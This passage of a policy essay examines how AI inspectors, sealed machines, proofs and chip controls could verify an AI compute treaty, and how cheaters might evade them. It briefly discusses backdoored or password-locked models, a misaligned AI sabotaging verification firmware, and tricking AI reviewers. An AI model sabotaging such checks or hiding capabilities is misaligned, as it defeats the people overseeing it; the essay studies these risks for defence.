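An AI model inside a sealed machine could do the reading instead. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposed something similar for inventors, who must describe an idea to sell it and risk the buyer using it for free. AI agents would judge the idea inside a trusted execution environment, so the inventor could disclose it safely. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argued more generally that a capable model can act as a trusted third party. In one of their examples, a regulator asks whether a company's code mishandles private data, and the model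 can answer only yes or no.

Harack and colleagues would put the sealed machine in a data centre in neutral territory that both sides have inspected. With that arrangement, checking the 10,000 chips could go like this:

1. The two governments agree on a model, the exact question ("Does any of this code train a model?"), the kinds of file the model may read, and the two permitted answers. They publish hashes of the model and the question.
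2. While the chips work, logging firmware or network taps record hashes of the code and data. The company keeps the files.
3. Engineers from both sides inspect the sealed machine and check that nothing can leave it except the answer.
4. The company delivers the files in encrypted form. The machine decrypts them, and an ordinary program compares them with the hashes from step 2.
5. The model reads the files. Another ordinary program discards everything the model writes except its yes or no, which it releases at a fixed time.
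6. The machine signs the answer together with the hashes of the model, the question and the files.
7. The engineers wipe the memory and cut the power. Shumailov and colleagues consider the power cut necessary because Nvidia's H100 can't itself guarantee that nothing remains.

Each side has different things to worry about beforehand.

| What could go wrong | Who worries | How to check |
|---|---|---|
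| The machine leaks the files | The company | Inspect the hardware and read the software |
| The verifier changes the question | The company | Compare its hash with the agreed one |
| The files aren't the ones the chips used | The verifier | Compare them with the hashes from step 2 |
| A different model gives the answer | Both | Compare the signed hash of its weights |
| The model misses disguised training | The verifier | Try it on disguised examples |
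| The model reports training that didn't happen | The company | Try it on innocent code, and let people review each yes |

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed machine in some cases. The company would run the agreed model on its own computers and prove that the model answered "no" about the files it had committed to. This works because the model's judgement is a calculation. At the speed that Attestable reports, proving 100,000 tokens would take about 33 minutes. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines harder cases, in which the check depends on something outside the computer, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test.

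### How much a yes or no gives away

Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 100 answers carry at most 100 bits. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it this way. Shorter secrets are less safe. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility among about a million, which might be enough to find an important training setting, and 256 questions can reveal a 256-bit encryption key. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how many the verifier may ask.

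A yes-or-no answer that both sides expect reveals much less than one bit. If both put the chance of a yes at 1%, the answer reveals about 0.08 bits on average. But a single bit can matter a great deal. Harack and colleagues give the example of a verifier who secretly tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, where the answer could expose a weakness in the other side's defences.

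The timing of an answer can also carry information. If the machine replied as soon as the model finished, and the delay could be any whole number of seconds up to 1,024, the delay could reveal ten more bits. To prevent this, the machine releases its answer in step 5 at a fixed time.

### What researchers have built

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that within one to four years AI could do substantial work on secret data and release only a harmless result. They suggested that two countries might jointly design an "evaluations bot" to test each other's models. Harack and colleagues know of no system that lets a developer prove exactly what computing it did while keeping all of it secret, but they think existing hardware could come close. Two prototypes can do parts of this.

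In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a sealed machine on Amazon's cloud that runs fixed safety tests on a secret model and publishes a signed score. Their version had no GPU, and a compressed model with 8 billion weights produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. They expect that a GPU with sealed computing could cut the overhead to about five times.

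Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on an H100 in its sealed mode. The models answered questions about private documents in ordinary sentences. Without extra protection, hostile questions made them reveal protected details in 49% to 100% of cases. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist these questions and added another model that checked each answer and rewrote any that revealed too much. With both defenses, no more than about 5% of answers leaked protected details for any kind of question they tried. The check took 8.6 seconds per answer, and the signatures added less than 0.2% to the running time.

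One leak in every 20 answers would be far too many for state secrets, although a program that passes on only a yes or no would block nearly all leaks. Duddu and He leave out attacks that read secrets from the hardware's power use or similar signals, which a state would certainly try. They also used small models. Ansari judged in April 2026 that sealed computing on Nvidia's chips suited tasks that fit on a single GPU. The GPU Duddu and He used has 94 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-weight model would need more than 20 of them.

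Neither prototype tested whether a model can judge code that somebody has written to fool it. An early experiment by Shumailov and colleagues shows that models can be poor at exact checks even when nobody is trying to fool them. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether colourings of small networks followed a simple rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. It could write a correct program to do the check more often than that. Models have improved enormously since then, but where a question has an exact answer, the model should still write a test that both sides can read and ordinary software can run. The model should judge only what no exact test covers.

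### Whose model, and whose machine

The company under inspection writes everything the AI inspector reads, so it can tailor its code to the model's weaknesses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes AI review of all code at high-risk organisations and identifies several problems. Someone might trick the reviewing models into ignoring their instructions, the models might lack the skill to do the review or might sabotage it, and outside inspectors would have to confirm that the right review happened every time.

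Even a weak AI inspector could catch a company that has to get many disguised jobs past it. If a forbidden run needed 100 such jobs and the model had an independent 5% chance of recognising each one, it would catch at least one with a probability of 99.4%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, since a disguise that fools the model once will probably fool it again. If the model's weights are public, the company can also test its disguises in advance, rewriting its code until the model no longer flags it. Keeping the weights secret prevents this, but then the company can't examine the model used to inspect it.

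The verifier needs correct answers from the model, while the company needs secrecy and protection from false accusations. The verifier could therefore bring its own secret model, provided the machine can release only one bit, a yes or a no, and neutral human inspectors investigate every yes before anyone acts on it. Harack and colleagues already want people available for such cases. To stop a verifier from secretly asking about camouflage, they suggest randomly replacing parts of its test with versions that both sides developed in the open. If the results change sharply, the test probably isn't what the verifier said it was.

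The two countries could avoid that problem by designing the model together, which Scher and Thiergart hope would reassure both that it contains no back door. But checking the finished model would not be enough. Harack and colleagues warn that a developer might lock a model's abilities behind a password so thoroughly that tests find no sign of them. Somebody could similarly train an inspector to answer "no" whenever the code contains a certain phrase, so both countries would have to watch the whole training process, including the data.

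Both states must also trust the machine that runs the test. Schnabl and colleagues note that everyone has to trust the maker of the sealed hardware, which for a Chinese ministry today would usually be an American company. Running the test on machines from several makers makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because a thief only has to break into one of the machines. Two states may find a sealed room easier to trust than a sealed chip, because both can guard and search the room.

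*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where trained experts can independently check physical measurements against objective standards. For example, one treaty required inspectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. There is no such standard for checking an AI inspector's verdict. Each side could still measure the inspector's error rate by giving it code for which the correct verdict is already known, without identifying it as a test, but this would only test the inspector on disguises that someone has already thought of.

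Another design gives each state its own AI agent inside the machine, and the agents decide what to tell each other. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether agents can tell when it is safe to talk. They had ten models, each acting for an inventor, answer a potential buyer in 2,000 simulated exchanges, and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it disclosed.

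| What the agent knew about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a sealed machine | 0.30 |
| It was in a sealed machine, according to its instructions | 0.45 |
| The same, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| The same, but the security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than they had with the instructions alone, and three disclosed less. An agent that believes an unsupported claim of security shouldn't be deciding when to reveal military secrets. Ordinary software can check the machine instead, before anyone loads the secrets into it.

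In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI auditors would be capable and reliable enough for treaty work. Without them, states could accept confined human inspectors, publish their code or accept more uncertainty. A treaty therefore doesn't strictly need an AI inspector, but some governments will not let any foreigner read their code, and an AI inspector may be the only way to check what that code does.

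### Hidden flaws in what an AI builds

A flaw in firmware that an AI wrote affects every chip that runs it, whereas a mistake by an AI inspector affects one answer. Such a flaw could let an owner forge a chip's location replies or let a foreign government switch off the chips.

The AI might make an error, but testing and everyday use reveal many errors because they aren't designed to escape notice. Alternatively, the company that made the AI, or a government with influence over it, might have trained it to weaken certain kinds of code. Tests would seldom reveal such a flaw, but it would benefit one state, so the other would have a strong reason to search for it. Finally, the AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI helping to secure a verification regime might sabotage it. This case is difficult because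 neither government gains from the flaw, and both might use AI systems with the same fault to review the work.

Machine-checked proof is the best protection against flaws because it works no matter how they got there. A proof checker examines every step, regardless of who wrote the proof. Checkers are small enough for each state to write its own and run it on its own computers, so an American engineer could accept a Chinese AI's proof without trusting the AI. People from both sides still have to agree on the theorem and on the description of the chip, including any physical leaks the proof has to cover. They should also require the proof to cover the finished machine code, because the software that translates source code into machine code could add a flaw.

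Open designs let any government, university or company look for flaws. Baker and colleagues note that openness also helps cheaters find ways around the equipment, especially if there is too little time to make it fully secure. Openness works best for parts such as signature checks, whose security doesn't depend on keeping the method secret. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the chip in the rack matches it.

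Each side could have its own AI review the other's work. If every review had an independent 50% chance of finding a planted flaw, at least one of three reviews would find it 88% of the time. If the three models had the same blind spots, perhaps from training on similar data, the chance would stay close to 50%. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors and nine AI models both had trouble finding sabotage in the same material. The humans had two audits by Claude Opus 4.8 to start from, could use other models and run experiments, and received feedback after each case. Firmware should be easier to review than research because engineers can test it against a specification, but Park and colleagues' agents also missed subtle flaws in circuit code.

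Human sign-off helps only if the people understand what they are signing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes meetings where the people responsible for AI-made work must explain it. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or compose their answers. Auditors may prepare with AI but must reach their verdict from their own understanding. Such audits are realistic for verification equipment if its code is short. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read a program the size of xv6's kernel in about 67 hours, but its 1.6-million-line proof would take about eight years of full-time work. People should therefore read the code and the theorem, and use a proof checker to verify the proof.

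None of these safeguards is complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a top level of assurance that might suit agreements between the United States and China, but says that even this level could miss evasion methods that are completely new.

### How dangerous the helper has to be

An AI helper is more dangerous the longer it works without supervision, the more it can reach outside its task, and the further ahead it plans. Verification jobs differ widely on all three. The times in the table are rough.

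| Job | Time working alone | What it has to reach | How people can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer one question about secret code | Minutes to hours | Nothing outside the machine | Try it on known cases |
| Prove firmware correct | Hours to days | The code and a proof checker | Run the checker |
| Design a circuit | Days | Chip-design software | Tests and formal checks, which miss some flaws |
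| Attack a prototype | Days | A copy of the device | See whether the attack works |
| Run a worldwide monitoring system | Years | Live data and perhaps off-switches | Hard to do before a failure matters |

Only the last job requires planning over years, and nobody has to give it to an AI. If engineers erase the inspector after every session and start a fresh copy, no copy can build up knowledge across sessions or wait for a better moment. But every copy would have any fault that was in the model from the start, so copies could favour the same false answer without communicating.

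Some people regard narrow engineering help from AI as low-risk. Developers have already released systems that can do it, so asking one to write a proof adds almost no danger. The AI needs no internet connection and no power over anything important, and a checker rejects invalid proofs. An AI could be very good at proving theorems about firmware without planning beyond the current theorem.

The opposing view is that the skills needed for this work also make an AI dangerous. To find a subtle flaw in a chip's defences, an AI has to understand how to break them, and it could use that understanding to hide a flaw where reviewers won't look. Carrying a project through weeks of unexpected problems also takes planning, which would be useful to an AI pursuing other aims. Scher and Thiergart share part of this worry, noting that a model capable enough for some verification tasks may not be trustworthy.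 Yudkowsky takes it much further in the debate over pivotal acts.

The right view depends largely on whether the AI's work can be checked easily and reliably. Proofs can be, and AI available in 2026 already writes them, so the low-risk view is convincing there. It is also convincing for attacks on a prototype in an isolated laboratory, as long as the laboratory keeps the results secure. It is weaker for circuit design, where tests do not cover every case, so people should keep AI-designed circuits small enough to review by hand.

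The AI inspector is the hardest case. Nobody can look up the right answer, and the company may have used a strong AI to disguise its code, so the verifier will want an inspector at least as capable. That pushes both governments towards the newest models, which people have had the least time to study. A treaty could reduce this pressure by adopting the strict rules Harack and colleagues suggest for writing code in simple, separate parts. The verifier could count any code that breaks those rules as unexplained chip-hours, and the owner would have to rewrite it more plainly or accept a stricter check. The inspector would then only have to recognise plain code, and an older model that both sides had tested for years might be good enough.

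## Does AI that helps to build verification help equally to defeat it?

An AI that can find a flaw in licensing firmware for the regulator can find the same flaw for an owner who wants to run chips without a licence. If both sides have equally good AI, their gains might cancel out, leaving the system no harder to beat than one built without AI. How far the gains cancel out depends mostly on how much of the system the defender can still repair. AI also makes it easier to cheat in some ways that don't require breaking into the system.

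### A race to find flaws

Suppose a chip's security has *N* flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *A*, and the defender finds and repairs each one with probability *D*. If the two search independently, the attacker ends up with *N* × *A* × (1 − *D*) usable flaws on average. The table shows this average for a chip with 20 flaws.

| Situation | *A* | *D* | Usable flaws on average | Chance of at least one |
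|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 64% |
| Both have AI, and the defender can make repairs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 64% |
| Both have AI, but nobody can change the finished chip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 99.7% |

When the defender goes from finding 0.5 of the flaws to finding 0.9, it misses a tenth of them instead of half. This fivefold reduction exactly cancels the attacker's fivefold gain, from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the defender's improvement looks smaller. If the flaws are in silicon that the factory has already made, the attacker keeps the whole gain.

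In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe used essentially the same formula to study what happens when both sides search harder. With 20 flaws, the attacker has on average 1.8 usable flaws when each side finds 10% of them, 5 when each finds 50%, 1.8 at 90%, and 0.2 at 99%. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in a long front and a large one can cover it.

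In 2025, AI was probably past the halfway point but not far past it. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). At those rates, an attacker with an equally good tool would have about 6 usable flaws out of 20. If the tool found the same flaws for both sides, the attacker would have only about 3, which the defender had found but not repaired. Garfinkel and Dafoe also calculated that overlapping discoveries favour the defender, and thought automated tools might overlap more than human experts do.

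An average of one usable flaw is still bad for a verifier, because a cheat may need only one. If an attacker finds every flaw in a chip with 20 flaws, the defender must have repaired each with a probability of about 99.7% to keep the chance of a break-in below 5%. With two flaws, the required probability falls to about 97.5%. Reducing the number of flaws is as useful as searching for them, and AI favours the defender here because a machine-checked proof can rule out whole classes of flaw, while attackers have no equivalent tool.

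### Repairs that the owner doesn't want

Finding flaws faster is of little use if repairs don't keep up. In the model of *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), faster discovery alone is not enough for defence. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that the slower of discovery and repair limits the speed of attack a defender can withstand.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result. It models flaws as a queue, where each waits until someone repairs or exploits it. In the paper's example, five flaws appear per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. If AI quadruples the rates at which flaws appear, attackers work and defenders repair, the queue stays the same length but attackers exploit 8.24 flaws in the same time. If the first two rates quadruple but defenders don't speed up, attackers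 exploit 13.23.

The rise to 8.24 comes from the assumption that flaws appear four times as often, since attackers exploit about 41% of them in both cases. That assumption suits software that developers change every day. Firmware that checks a licence could stay almost unchanged for years, so the number of flaws left in it would fall as defenders found and fixed them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model fits such firmware better because it assumes a fixed number of flaws.

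Neither model accounts for chip owners who do not want security flaws fixed. A bank wants security updates for its computers, but a state that plans to cheat would rather keep the flawed firmware. A regulator can get around this by licensing only chips that attest to running the new version. That works if the update arrives before the owner has used the flaw to extract a chip's key, because an owner who has the key can sign a false statement about which firmware is running.

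The defender therefore needs a head start, and the time available for repairs varies enormously.

| Where the flaw is | How the defender repairs it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection routine | Inspectors change what they do | Days |
| Firmware | The maker signs an update | Weeks to months |
| Add-on network card or FPGA | Engineers load a corrected design or swap the part | Months |
| The AI chip itself | The maker redesigns it and owners replace the old ones | Years |

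If defenders get a new model six months before anyone else and need two months to repair firmware, they finish with four months to spare. Six months is too short to replace a chip, but the verifier would know to stop relying on it. Inspectors, cameras and restricted cabling could then cover the older chips. Waiting for those chips to wear out would take too long. If total computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will be only about 15% of the total in two years, but they will still equal about 3,000 times the 13,000 H100s needed for a nine-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

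Under a treaty, it is also unclear who should get a new model first. If the United States and China check each other, each has to defend the equipment in the other's data centres and might attack the equipment in its own. An American company that gave a new model to the US government first would help it do both. The company would have to report any flaws it found in the shared equipment to both governments, or to a neutral body that could order repairs.

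The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in computer security generally, and says the answer depends partly on who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards developers follow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that greater investment helps defenders only if they make it. A government could weaken a verification system just by not paying people to maintain it.

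### Equipment older than the AI that attacks it

Scher and Thiergart worry about a larger jump in attackers' ability. They write that people are planning verification tools for today's opponents, but governments may agree to limits only once AI matches human experts at many tasks. They cite a RAND study of data-centre security that describes the strongest attackers as operations of about 1,000 people with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Few states can mount such an operation now. With expert-level AI, a top operation might instead have 100,000 AI workers.

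Controls built into chips are slow to replace, so they could face such attackers with defences designed years earlier. Scher and Thiergart think even cryptography might fail, including the newer kinds meant to resist quantum computers. They note that defenders can use AI too, and can update some tools over time, but they don't think this is enough if AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything. They expect that verifiers would then need new tools, and that trying to design them now is probably futile.

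Their argument is strongest for firmware and cryptography, because thousands of copies of an AI can search code or work on mathematics at the same time. It is weaker for physical protection. Suppose a laboratory needs a day to extract a key from one chip. Extra AI workers may help it find a quicker method, but they don't give it more microscopes. AI should affect cameras and inspectors least.

The timing of a treaty matters as much as the type of tool. A treaty that held back AI development would also hold back the AI available for attacking its verification equipment. If governments adopted limits early, they would have to defend the equipment against models similar to today's, plus any that a cheat trained in secret. If they waited, they would face the opponents Scher and Thiergart describe.

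### Weaknesses in cryptography

Part of their warning about cryptography came true in December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

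The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a program can follow its specification perfectly and still have them. For example, Ho and colleagues' proofs of Microsoft's cryptographic library show that the code follows the published standards, but not that the methods in those standards are unbreakable. According to the companies, the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and don't immediately threaten the public. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

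Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA told operators to look for several methods based on elliptic curves, which allow shorter keys than RSA. He infers that the common 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The agency still accepts RSA with long keys and a larger, 384-bit curve where operators can't yet use the new standards.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reads the advice in much the same way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Because RSA is still acceptable, he thinks AI has probably made no progress on factoring large numbers, which RSA relies on being hard. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum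 Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Prince may know more than the two outside readers, or he may just be giving cautious advice to people who need to replace both methods anyway.

Neither company mentioned AI chips, so any effect on verification depends on which method each tool uses.

| Part of verification | What it relies on | What is public as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation, location replies and licences | Digital signatures | Probably at risk with 256-bit elliptic curves, if Valsorda is right; less clear with RSA or larger curves |
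| Some zero-knowledge proofs | Pairings, a technique that uses elliptic curves | The NSA lists pairings among the methods to look for, without saying why |
| Other zero-knowledge proofs, and hashes of training records | Hash functions | No sign of a weakness |
| Secret files sent to an inspection machine | Encryption | A rival who copies the files now might be able to read them later |

If somebody could work out a private key from the matching public key, they would never have to open the chip, so even the best enclosure would be useless. The cost of recovering each key would still matter. The US government says the advances don't present an "immediate and widespread threat", and Valsorda thinks that wording could describe an attack that few organisations can afford. If each key cost $1 million to recover, faking the replies of 13,000 chips would cost $13 billion. But a cheat who recovered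 the single key used by the maker to sign firmware, or by the regulator to sign licences, could forge firmware or licences that every chip relying on that key would accept. Those signing keys should move to stronger methods first.

Switching to a new signature method is hard when the old one is built into the chip. Petrie's off-switches, the thousands of small circuits that each check a licence, have the regulator's public key wired in at the factory. If the signature method failed, anyone able to forge licences could keep those chips running until they wore out. Designers could require two signatures based on different kinds of mathematics, so that a cheat would have to break both. This would take up more of the chip, but the original design used very little of it. The NSA's advice allows a similar combination of old and new methods for encryption.

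*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to switch methods as the real measure of readiness. A verifier can switch easily only while the old method still works, because a chip can then use its old key to authenticate its new one. Once other people can forge the old key, that message proves nothing, and somebody has to visit the chip. At ten minutes each, re-enrolling 700,000 chips by hand would take about 60 people a full year. An early warning like the one in December is therefore useful even to a verifier whose chips nobody can yet attack.

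Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research partly by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third developer could too. Their findings also mean that a chip maker can't assume a method is safe just because mathematicians have studied it for decades. Post-quantum methods are newer, and Anthropic has published separate results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main new standards. SMBlog judges these results important to researchers but of little immediate practical relevance.

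### When a breach needs less compute

Even perfect chip security would not stop a cheater who no longer needed many chips. As training methods improve, a treaty has to keep lowering its compute threshold to prevent the same AI capabilities. Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what threshold each policy stops working, which they call its enforcement breaking point.

They find that the search for hidden chips fails first, once sites have fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 H100s running for nine months does about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the hypothetical limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is already close to the point where the search fails. The next table assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability by two-thirds every year, and that the treaty lowers its limit to match.

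| Years from now | Limit on one run | H100s needed over nine months | Power | What the site might look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 13,000 | 13 MW | A small building with unusually large cooling towers |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 4,300 | 4 MW | Possibly still unusual |
| 2 | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,400 | 1.4 MW | A building with the same chillers as a hospital |
| 4 | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 160 | 0.16 MW | Two 12-metre containers |

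AI that speeds up AI research would make the compute needed for a given capability fall faster, and the verifier can't fix this the way a developer patches a software flaw. The verifier can use AI to search for smaller sites, but a site that draws a steady load of about 100 kilowatts is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers. One proposal would already monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether bans on some kinds of research could slow the fall in compute requirements.

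They think the checks on known chips and on new chips are more robust. Inspectors monitor each known chip individually, so a lower threshold doesn't by itself weaken the system. That is true if every chip is monitored continuously, but a verifier who relies on compute accounting would find small runs harder to detect. At a site with 700,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 1.4% of the year's chip-hours, but a run of 4 × 10²⁴ takes 0.05%, which ordinary repairs and record-keeping errors could easily hide.

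A falling threshold also weakens chip security, because a cheater then needs to extract fewer keys. Equipment that was good enough can become inadequate even if attackers get no better at breaking it.

### Many small sites

A cheater can also divide a training run among several sites. Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, but in the kinds of distributed training that need the least communication, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their copies. The copies diverge in the meantime, so the run usually needs more computing in total.

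Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 H100s split across 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. They assume for illustration that this would cost 30% more than training in one place, which a state determined to cheat could easily afford.

The evidence that developers could train the strongest models over slow connections is incomplete. Google trained its largest early Gemini model across several data centres, but it used its own fast network and kept the sites synchronised throughout. INTELLECT-1 was trained across continents over far slower connections, but it was a small model.

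If a cheat could split a training run across sites, the hypothetical run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 17,000 H100s at a 30% penalty, and the cheat could put 1,000 in each of 17 buildings. Each building would look ordinary from above, but it would need staff, deliveries, electricity and a cover story. If every site had an independent 5% chance of being exposed, the verifier would have a 58% chance of finding at least one, and the people and records there could lead to the others. Splitting a run therefore protects a cheat against satellites much better than against whistleblowers.

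A register of individual chips still works when a cheater spreads them out, but it would miss ordinary gaming graphics cards. Scher and Thiergart warn that pooling large numbers of these cards could cause serious problems for verification and for the owners' privacy, though they think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice such a large attempt.

### New ways to make chips

A state could also make its own chips and never register them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no covert factory could produce frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for the coming years. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that a superintelligent AI could invent a way to make advanced chips without the suppliers that inspectors watch. Available AI is far from able to do this. Even a good new method would need machines,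 pure materials and trained technicians, and better designs would only partly shorten the time needed to get them.

A falling threshold makes older factories more useful to anyone trying to cheat. A nine-month run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 130 H100s. If a simpler chip did a tenth as much work, 1,300 would be enough, a tiny order for a chip factory. These chips might not need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging either, in which case inspectors watching those supplies would not detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before secret chip production becomes the main problem, since a secret factory would be larger than the secret data centre it supplied. They also suggest tracking the machines that make chips, which a state would have to buy or build long before its factory produced anything.

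## How much time would AI save, and is it worth waiting for?

Verification equipment is less useful the later it arrives, because each year cheaters need less compute and have better AI for attacking the equipment. AI could help it arrive sooner by speeding up design, proofs and programming. It does much less to speed up manufacturing the equipment, testing prototypes by attacking them in a laboratory, or installing the equipment in data centres.

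### Where the months go

Suppose a team wants to build a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure and fit it to AI chips. For illustration, assume that design takes 18 months, prototypes and tests take 9, and roll-out takes 12, or 39 in total. AI that tripled the speed of design would cut that stage to 6 months and the whole project to 27, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI finished the design instantly, the other work would still take 21 months, so the project would be less than twice as fast.

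This is Amdahl's law. If work that takes up a share *p* of the total time is done *k* times as fast, the whole goes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*k*) times as fast. Here *p* is 18/39, or 46%.

The other steps take time because each needs the result of the one before. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes the sequence for a chip. The factory turns the finished layout into photomasks, which work like stencils for light. Hundreds of steps then build up the circuit on the wafer in layers. Usually a different plant cuts the wafer into chips, tests and packages them, and tests them again at extreme temperatures and voltages. Attacks on the enclosure can't start until one has been built, and fixing a weakness means building another. A certifying laboratory needs the final version, since a later change could invalidate its tests.

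Some of this work can overlap. Programmers can write firmware on an FPGA while the factory makes the chip, and several laboratories can attack copies of a prototype at once. AI can also reduce the number of prototype rounds. If the nine months contain two equal rounds and a better design makes the second unnecessary, the 27-month project takes 22.5 months.

### A real schedule

The best-documented recent case is Jalapeño, the OpenAI chip that AI helped to design. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date the start to mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months later. OpenAI (2026) counts nine months because it starts from the initial design. By late August 2026, engineers had worked with finished chips for three months, so the chips arrived about six months after tape-out. A revised version was already in the factory. OpenAI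 planned to install its first Jalapeños by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027.

| Step | Illustration | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 18 months | 16 months, from hiring to tape-out |
| Prototypes and tests | 9 months | 13 months, from tape-out to planned first use |
| Roll-out | 12 months | 12 months, from first use to most of the output |
| Total | 39 months | 41 months |

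The Jalapeño column already includes AI's help, though Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* attributes some of the speed to Broadcom's reuse of its own circuits. If AI were responsible for the entire cut in design time, from the usual 18 to 24 months down to 9, it would have made design 2 to 2.7 times as fast. With the 25 months from tape-out to volume production included, the whole project would have gone only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

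AI did help after the design stage. OpenAI says in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI shortened its measurement and verification work, and that it got three unplanned models running well on the chip within two months. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production at that point.

A guarantee processor is far smaller than Jalapeño, so it should be quicker to design. But it would also have to be tested against a state trying to cut it open, which Jalapeño didn't need because OpenAI controls the data centres that will use it.

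### Waiting or starting now

Now suppose that the AI that triples design speed will arrive in a year. A team that waits 12 months for it and then works for 27 finishes at month 39. A team that starts now and never uses the AI also finishes at month 39. A team that starts now and adopts the AI when it arrives does the remaining six months of design work in two and finishes at month 35.

| AI arrives in | Wait for it | Start now without it | Start now, adopt it on arrival |
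|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | month 33 | month 39 | month 31 |
| 12 months | month 39 | month 39 | month 35 |
| 18 months | month 45 | month 39 | month 39 |
| 24 months | month 51 | month 39 | month 39 |

Starting now and adopting the AI later is never slower than the alternatives, but its advantage over waiting can be small. Suppose the AI makes design work *k* times faster and arrives after *A* months, while people are still designing. The early start then saves *A*/*k* months, because the AI would have needed that long to do the work people did in those *A* months.

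The example also understates the help available from today's AI. If existing AI already doubles the speed of design, a team that starts now finishes in 30 months, and only nine of those are design. Stronger AI could save at most those nine months of design, so a team that waits a year for it can finish sooner only if the AI also shortens the factory work, the tests or the roll-out.

IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research will be fully automated in 2028, and a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A 27-month project starting in December 2026 would end in March 2029, and a 39-month one in March 2030. Both would be too late for 2028 but well ahead of 2032. If the company leaders are right, limits would have to rely at first on inspectors, records and location software.

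### How fast new chips replace old ones

A control built into new chips doesn't affect the chips already in use, but new chips soon outnumber old ones. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, the share that has a new feature *t* months after the feature became standard is 1 − 2^(−*t*/9). The table also shows slower growth, with total capacity doubling every 18 months.

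| Months since every new chip had the feature | Share of capacity, doubling every 9 months | Share of capacity, doubling every 18 months |
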